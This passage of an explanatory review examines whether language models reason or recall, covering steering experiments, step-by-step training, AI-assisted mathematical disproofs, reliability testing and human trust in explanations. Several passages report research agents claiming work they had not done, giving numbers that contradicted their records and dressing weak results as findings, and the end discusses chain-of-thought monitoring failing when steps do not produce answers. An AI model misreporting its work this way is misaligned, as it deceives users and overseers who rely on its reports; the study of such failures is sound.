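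They then replaced the model's activity h with h + αr while it answered, where r is this direction and a positive α moves the activity towards the reasoning end. On the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro, this raised Gemma2-9B's accuracy from 29.2% to 44.7%, but Mistral-7B's only from 20.8% to 21.7%. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 0.8 to 4.1 points. The researchers chose the sign of α for each type of question and tuned its size beforehand, so the experiment shows that the direction affects answers, but not that the models use it to choose between recall and reasoning.

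Hong and colleagues' most relevant test compares GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, a version of it with new names and numbers. Pushing the models towards the memory end hurt their accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where a gentle push helped slightly. They infer that the models had partly memorised GSM8K. Both sets need the same methods, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the result.

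Most of the other evidence compares different kinds of question, and there the direction might register only what a question is about. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, examined this in August 2026 with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. He took 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions of similar length and tried to sort them by several methods:

| Information used to sort the questions | Accuracy |
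|---|---|
| Length of the question | 64.8% |
| Words in the question | 96.0% |
| One direction in the model's activity | 99.8% |
| All 1,024 dimensions of the activity | 99.8% |

One direction therefore worked as well as all the dimensions together, which supports Hong and colleagues' description. But a program that used only vocabulary did nearly as well. Nabi concludes that the direction separates these two groups of questions and may not be a general marker of reasoning.

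The direction also moved during training. Nabi compared the model with a public version trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.45, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. The new direction still sorted the questions almost perfectly. Anyone using such a signal to monitor a model would therefore have to measure it again after each round of training.

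Nabi didn't push the activity along the direction, so his results don't contradict Hong and colleagues' interventions. Hong and colleagues also found that one direction worked across English and Chinese, which shared vocabulary can't easily explain, although maths questions contain numbers in every language. A better test would use problems of a single type, some that the model has memorised and some that it has to work out. The comparison of GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic comes close.

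### How next-token prediction can teach steps

Training a model to predict the next token rewards it for imitating text. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) argue that whether the model also learns to reason depends on how far back in the text the next token's causes lie. If the last few tokens contain enough to choose the next one, the model can learn each small transition separately and join them in new orders, but if the next token depends on a long stretch of earlier text, the model has to match that whole stretch to something similar from training.

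A road map shows why short steps are easier to learn. Suppose ten towns lie in a row with three roads between each town and the next. There are only 27 roads but 3⁹ = 19,683 routes from one end to the other, and a traveller who knows the 27 roads can follow any of the routes. Nadgir and colleagues prove that if E is the number of roads and a learner sees random complete routes, then covering all but a fraction ε of the routes takes on average no more than

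E / ε

examples. In this case, 540 routes would be enough to cover 95% of them. When they trained small transformers on artificial problems of this kind, some models learned over 95% of the possible paths after seeing about one path in every hundred billion.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve equations such as

−4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122

One version named each operation and wrote out the resulting equation, such as "subtract 10 from both sides" followed by −4(2x + 13) = −132, continuing until it reached x = 10. Another named the operations but left out the intermediate equations. A third gave only the answer.

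| Training examples | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Operations and every intermediate equation | 97.3% |
| Operations only | 58.7% |
| Answer only | 56.4% |

Naming the operations without writing the equations brought almost no benefit. The model trained on operations alone also reached 16.6% of its correct answers through faulty steps, while the one that wrote every equation never did. The operations-only model had evidently learned to guess the answer from the look of the whole problem, without using the steps it wrote.

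The same held for stories about who knows where an object is. A model that wrote out everyone's current beliefs after each event answered 86.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 43.8% for a model whose replies were roughly as long but described only what had changed.

Writing every equation had a drawback. When the experimenters inserted random operations into the working, models that relied on their intermediate equations made more mistakes than those that didn't. A model that derives each step from the previous one carries forward any error in that step. Nadgir and colleagues therefore recommend writing intermediate results often, but not after every operation.

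Larger models also seem to work mostly from recent text. Nadgir and colleagues let Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B see only the question and the latest part of their own reasoning, about a tenth of its usual length. Both models kept roughly 90% of their accuracy on GSM8K and 80% on MATH-500. The 14B model kept three-quarters of its GSM8K accuracy with only its 70 most recent tokens, but solved no problems with 70 random earlier ones.

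Prystawski and colleagues had already explained how a model can link facts that never appeared together. The new work adds that the intermediate results should be explicit in the training text. It also makes a sharp division between memory and reasoning harder to defend, because each short transition is a learned pattern and only the order in which the model combines them is new. But the kind of problem was set in advance for the equation solver, so it didn't need the separate skill of choosing a method for an unfamiliar problem.

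### A conjecture that experts believed

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs. Choosing another distance in the grid, and shrinking the grid until that distance becomes 1, can give more. For instance, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside the original grid has 16 others at distance √65 but only 4 at distance 1. Using larger numbers of this sort, Erdős obtained a number of pairs that grows slightly faster than n, with an exponent that stays above 1 but shrinks towards it as n increases. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

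In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The model can't have recalled the answer from the literature, because the prevailing belief there was that the conjecture was true.

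The model could recall the ingredients of the proof. Nine mathematicians checked it and wrote a simpler version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They trace one important idea to work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh on a different question. Another, the *infinite class field tower*, is an endless sequence of ever larger number systems that mathematicians had used to design codes and pack spheres.

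The model combined them in an unusual way. Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. He kept this number system and used more and more primes, while the model's proof keeps the primes fixed and makes the number system larger and larger. Sawin explains that experts had little reason to try this, because replacing Erdős's number system with any other single system gives a result no better than his, so nothing suggested that a sequence of systems would help. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the systems grow, but he found the idea "very scary" and made no progress.

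People supplied the problem, checked the argument and did much of the work on the final presentation. OpenAI gave a collection of Erdős's problems to a general-purpose model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or equipped with a system for searching through proofs. Alon and colleagues report that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the write-up with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The mathematicians later found that parts of the argument were more complicated than necessary.

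The model seems to have chosen the main steps itself, by searching. Arul Shankar, who read its chain of thought, reports that it tried many ideas from across mathematics, moved quickly from one to the next, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. It spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, although the common belief was that none existed. OpenAI's announcement doesn't quote the prompt, though, so we can't tell from it whether the wording encouraged this. The written reasoning may also omit part of what happened, and Timothy Gowers suggests that each written step may involve much more computation than it shows.

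A second system may have found the same approach. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro, working in a group of agents with no internet access, arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution over 15 rounds. The people running the agents already knew that the conjecture was false. The result is independent evidence only if Gemini's training data ended before the May announcement.

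### A counterexample of unknown origin

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The *Jacobian determinant* measures how the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. A map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere never folds or crushes space locally, and the conjecture stated that another polynomial map could always undo it. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, dates the question to 1939.

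In July 2026 Levent Alpöge published a counterexample in three dimensions that came from work with Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three. For the second point, the last line gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and a reader can check the rest in a few minutes.

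Finding the map was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao calculates that as many as 1,299 coefficients of the determinant had to be zero, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search was therefore very unlikely to succeed.

Mathematicians soon explained the example with familiar algebra. Tao starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear part, so three different pairs give the same product. He then restricts the polynomials until this multiplication becomes a map from three-dimensional space to itself, but he has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one convenient coincidence that remains. Van den Essen (2026) reaches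 a counterexample by very elementary means in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

These explanations show that known techniques were enough, but not that the model used them. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, writes that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the example. According to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. It is therefore good evidence that a person and a model together found something new, but much weaker evidence about which of them chose the steps.

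The history of a related result, reported in *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026), is clearer. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro produced a counterexample in four variables with no human help after the first prompt. But in that prompt, the person told the model that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a small counterexample to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture might therefore exist. The person had supplied the direction of the search, and the model still had to find the counterexample. Given that result, Claude Fable 5 then found a version with three variables.

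### Does reasoning need more than recombination?

On one view, recombining learned methods is reasoning. People learn their methods too, and a mathematician who combines two known techniques to settle an open question has reasoned. Shankar calls the unit-distance argument a very "human" proof and credits the model with original ideas. Ruis and colleagues similarly regard drawing on general procedures as a sign of reasoning in much simpler problems. Tsimerman warns against judging a step obvious after seeing the finished proof.

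The opposing view is that real reasoning also requires a new idea, or at least an understanding of why a method works. Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture, because he believed a proof would have needed a major new idea. Thomas Bloom notes that the counterexample introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a suitable group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had looked for one, but that they had no reason to look.

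Gowers suggests a way to turn this into a question of degree. Take the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t

because someone without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. Ten bits of hints allow 1,024 possibilities, and 50 bits allow about a million billion. For the unit-distance problem, "look for a counterexample" might be a single bit, though a surprising one. Another hint would be to let the number systems grow while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and that Guth and Katz's celebrated proof about a related problem of Erdős would need a longer one. He wrote this in May 2026 and expected AI to solve many problems that would be harder to explain away.

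His measure avoids the weakness of both views. If any recombination counts as reasoning, so does putting new numbers into a formula because the question looks familiar, which led models to give wrong answers to altered problems. If reasoning requires a major new idea, most people hardly ever reason, and a student who solves an unfamiliar geometry problem with known theorems isn't reasoning. It makes more sense to ask how much the solver had to choose and whether those choices depended on the problem.

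By that standard, the unit-distance proof is strong evidence of reasoning, even though nearly all its parts were already known. Solving for a slope is weak evidence, unless the problem forces a choice. The line through (2, 3) and (2, 11) forces one because the usual formula would divide by zero. But the JavaScript function that influenced Cohere's models begins by checking for this case, so a model could have learned to notice the exception too.

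## When can unprompted reasoning be relied on?

Users can rely on a model's unprompted reasoning when something other than the reasoning confirms the answer, such as a calculation, a test or a document they can look up. Without such a check, they have to judge the answer from the reply itself, and fluent steps are a poor guide to whether it is right. The most useful check depends on what might have gone wrong:

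| Failure | How it shows | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't start reasoning | A short reply with no intermediate results, and a better answer when the user asks for steps | Ask for steps, and leave room for them in the format, length limit and effort setting |
| It applies the wrong template | A tidy solution that overlooks a condition in the question | Change that condition and see whether the answer changes as it should |
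| It reasons well but slips | A sound method with one wrong line, or answers that differ from run to run | Repeat the question, let a program do the arithmetic, and check the result |
| Its steps didn't produce the answer | Often no visible sign, though sometimes the answer doesn't follow from the steps | Check the answer by other means, and don't treat the steps as a record of its cause |

### What the remedies achieve

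Asking for steps costs little. In Akimitsu's economics test, adding "Provide a complete explanation." raised the share of replies with an explanation from 58.3% to 92.8%, and accuracy from 49% to 56%. The cost per correct answer rose from 2.8 to 3.1 cents. The average gain in accuracy is modest partly because most replies already had an explanation. If the request helped only by adding explanations where they were missing, it raised accuracy on those replies by about 18 points (6.2 / 34.5). This estimate is rough because the request may also have improved explanations that the models would have written anyway.

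Meincke and colleagues found that when models without a built-in reasoning stage were asked to reason step by step, their replies took 35–600% longer than direct answers, typically 5 to 15 seconds more. Users can also prevent a model from reasoning by demanding a direct answer or a format with no space for working.

A wrong template is harder to notice because the reply looks complete. When Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage to the problems, the share of replies with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the share in which the answer followed from the written reasoning hardly changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. A reader who checks only whether the answer follows from the reasoning would therefore miss most of these errors.

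Repeating the question doesn't reliably reveal that a model has applied the wrong template either. With the irrelevant passage present, models without a reasoning mode were right less often but slightly more likely to give the same answer in all five runs. Models that reason by default became slightly less consistent.

Users also cannot safely skip the problems that a model rates as easy. The passage lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on the problems that models had rated easiest and by 6.1 points on those they had rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because models had never solved many of the hardest problems, so they had less accuracy to lose.

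Taking the majority answer from several runs corrects occasional slips but makes habitual errors more frequent. If a model is right 80% of the time and its runs are independent, a majority of five runs will be right 94% of the time. But if it is right only 40% of the time because it usually applies the same wrong template, the majority will be right 32% of the time.

*Blind Spots* (2026) compared small models with the strongest ones on command-line tasks. Giving the small models repeated attempts closed much of the gap, so some of their failures were on tasks they could solve. However, they were much worse at recognising which attempts had succeeded. Repeated attempts are therefore most useful when a separate test can identify the right answer.

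Reasoning steps that didn't produce the answer do little harm if the user needs only the answer and can check it. They matter to a teacher who is marking a method, or a bank that has to explain why it refused a loan. Researchers test whether the steps produced the answer by altering them or planting hints. This takes many runs, and a single reply is rarely enough to tell. On Akimitsu's unaltered problems, models that were asked to explain gave the right answer in 62.2% of replies but correct reasoning in only 57.9%. At least 4 in 100 replies therefore had the right answer without correct reasoning, though some of these contained no explanation at all.

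### A worked test with 200 problems

A test on the user's own problems is more informative than a public benchmark because it covers the work the model will do, and private problems are less likely to have been in the training data. Suppose a shop uses a model to work out refunds from customers' messages. The shop collects 200 past cases with known answers and writes an altered version of each, changing one condition so that the correct answer is different.

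The shop refunds the full price within 30 days and half the price after that. In one case, a customer returns an £80 coat after 20 days, so the answer is £80. In the altered version, the customer returns it after 40 days, so the answer is £40. This change adds a step to the calculation, so the shop should make about half of its changes in the opposite direction, from a late return to an early one, to keep the altered set from being harder overall.

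The shop then runs the problems in four ways. All the figures in this example are invented:

| Version | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Original question alone | 170 |
| Original question, direct answer required | 120 |
| Original question, steps requested | 174 |
| Altered question alone | 140 |

The drop from 170 to 120 suggests that written steps help on these problems and that the model usually writes them unasked, which the shop can confirm by reading the replies. Asking for steps adds only four correct answers, so a failure to start reasoning is not the main problem. If the model had scored 125 with the question alone, adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for steps would have fixed most of the problem.

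The altered questions show a more serious weakness. Because each altered question has its own original, the shop can compare them pair by pair:

| | Altered version solved | Altered version failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original solved | 132 | 38 |
| Original failed | 8 | 22 |

*McNemar's test* is a standard method for paired results of this kind. It sets aside the 154 pairs in which the model solved both versions or neither, because they don't help to show which version is harder for it. If the changes made no difference, the remaining 46 pairs should split roughly evenly, like 46 tosses of a coin. With b pairs solved only in the original form and c solved only in the altered form, the statistic is

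χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|38 − 8| − 1)² / 46 = 841 / 46 ≈ 18.3

Subtracting 1 is the *continuity correction*, which adjusts for comparing whole-number counts with a smooth curve. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. The value here is 18.3, and a fair coin would split as unevenly as 38 to 8 only about once in 100,000 sets of 46 tosses. The drop is 15 percentage points, plus or minus about 6.

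A test of this size can still miss a real weakness. If the same 46 pairs had split 30 to 16, the model would have lost 7 points, but the statistic would have been 3.67, just under the threshold.

McNemar's test shows that the model does worse on the altered questions, but not why. Suppose that in 25 of the 38 pairs solved only in the original form, the model answers the altered version with the original answer, such as £80 for the coat returned late. As in the lily-pad example, repeating the original answer this often suggests that the model is overlooking the changed condition rather than making ordinary slips.

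Without the repeats, 13 failures remain, against 8 pairs that went the opposite way. The statistic is then only 16 / 21 ≈ 0.8, which is no clear sign that the altered questions were harder. The shop should still check how often the model wrongly gives the full price in other cases, since every message contains it.

If repeat runs show the same pattern, asking the model for longer working is unlikely to be the best fix. The shop could instead have the model extract the price and return date, and let an ordinary program apply the refund rule. If the 38 wrong answers had been scattered, it would make more sense to run those questions several times and look for occasional mistakes.

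### Checkable and open-ended tasks

The shop can run this test because every case has a known answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides tasks by whether such an answer exists. In a *fully verifiable* task, the input determines the correct output. In an *ideally verifiable* task, the input would determine it if some missing context were added. For example, a refund calculation is ideally verifiable until the shop puts its refund policy in the prompt, which makes it fully verifiable. In an *unverifiable* task, such as giving open-ended advice, no amount of context would determine the correct output.

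Models can now complete some long and messy tasks that have a clear test of success. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that an *agent*, a model that carries out a task by operating software, built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store. A person had to step in once, after the agent could no longer find some login details.

Research with no fixed test of success has gone much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers scored the agents' versions 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

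The agents tested their ideas on small datasets, some of them made by hand, and presented weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats and carried on in the same direction. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same faults.

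In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote 15 papers on open scientific problems, following directions proposed by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. The most common reasons were that a paper claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. These failures resemble an unfaithful chain of thought on a larger scale, except that here the saved files showed the mismatch between the paper and the work.

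The figure of 114 may be somewhat too high. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), GPT-6 Astra graded each paper four times, and failing a single criterion was enough to fail the check. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro applied such criteria with 94.7% accuracy on research tasks. If its errors were independent, a checker that accurate would judge a set of 20 criteria without error only about a third of the time. Anyone using one model to check another should therefore first test the checker on work that people have already graded.

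A task can also have a checkable result even when its method is open-ended. Nobody knew how to solve the unit-distance problem, for example, but mathematicians could verify the proof. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another case, in which agents had to discover a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Having a clear measure made it possible to see that the agents had failed, but it didn't make the technique easier to discover.

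Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The studies above support the claim that there is a gap, but not that it is growing. Showing growth would require running the same open-ended test at different times. The evidence is also not fully independent of their claim, since all three writers took part in the two-paper study.

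Reliability also varies widely among tasks whose results people can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research work without human help. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, so such estimates go out of date quickly.

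Passing a check shows only what the check covers. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing who or what had written them. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had actually accepted. After adjusting for that strictness, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests. Their reasons ranged from poor style to failure to fix the problem. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, as a human programmer normally would.

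### How people judge answers with fluent steps

When people have no outside check, they tend to judge an answer by its explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured how well this works. They showed 125 high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult problems from an engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. Five groups saw different explanations:

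| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning accepted right answers more often than people who saw none, but they were no better at rejecting wrong answers. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right, which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

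Showing arguments on both sides gave the best results on wrong answers. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so the 7-point improvement over showing nothing could be due to chance. Asking a model to argue against its own answer is still worth trying because it takes little effort.

People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 43.9% of those they accepted were wrong. People most often said that the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer (83.0% of responses, against 56.5% for the full reasoning). But a different model had written those arguments afterwards, so they couldn't have been a record of how R1 reached its answer.

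Readers also miss some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning about moral situations and asked 800 people whether the reasoning they read contained an error. People reported one 69.0% of the time when the reasoning contradicted itself and 66.3% when it included invented details, but only 39.4% when an important step was missing. They reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. When Park and colleagues examined reasoning that models had written without planted errors, missing steps were the most common fault. Reasoning that leaves out a hint the model used has a gap of this kind.

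On moral questions with no agreed way to check the answer, confident wording made people less likely to report an error but did not change how much they trusted the model. Their trust closely followed whether they agreed with its verdict (correlation 0.82). Readers may do better on a calculation they can follow line by line.

Overseeing a model by reading its reasoning, for example to catch it breaking a rule, works only if the model both writes out its steps and uses them. If the model answers directly, the overseer has nothing to read. If something else produced the answer, the overseer may approve an argument that had no influence on that answer. An overseer outside the company may also see only a summary, which can leave out the step that matters. Reading the reasoning is most informative on problems too long for the model to solve without writing, and least informative on short questions,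 where a hint or a remembered answer can be enough.
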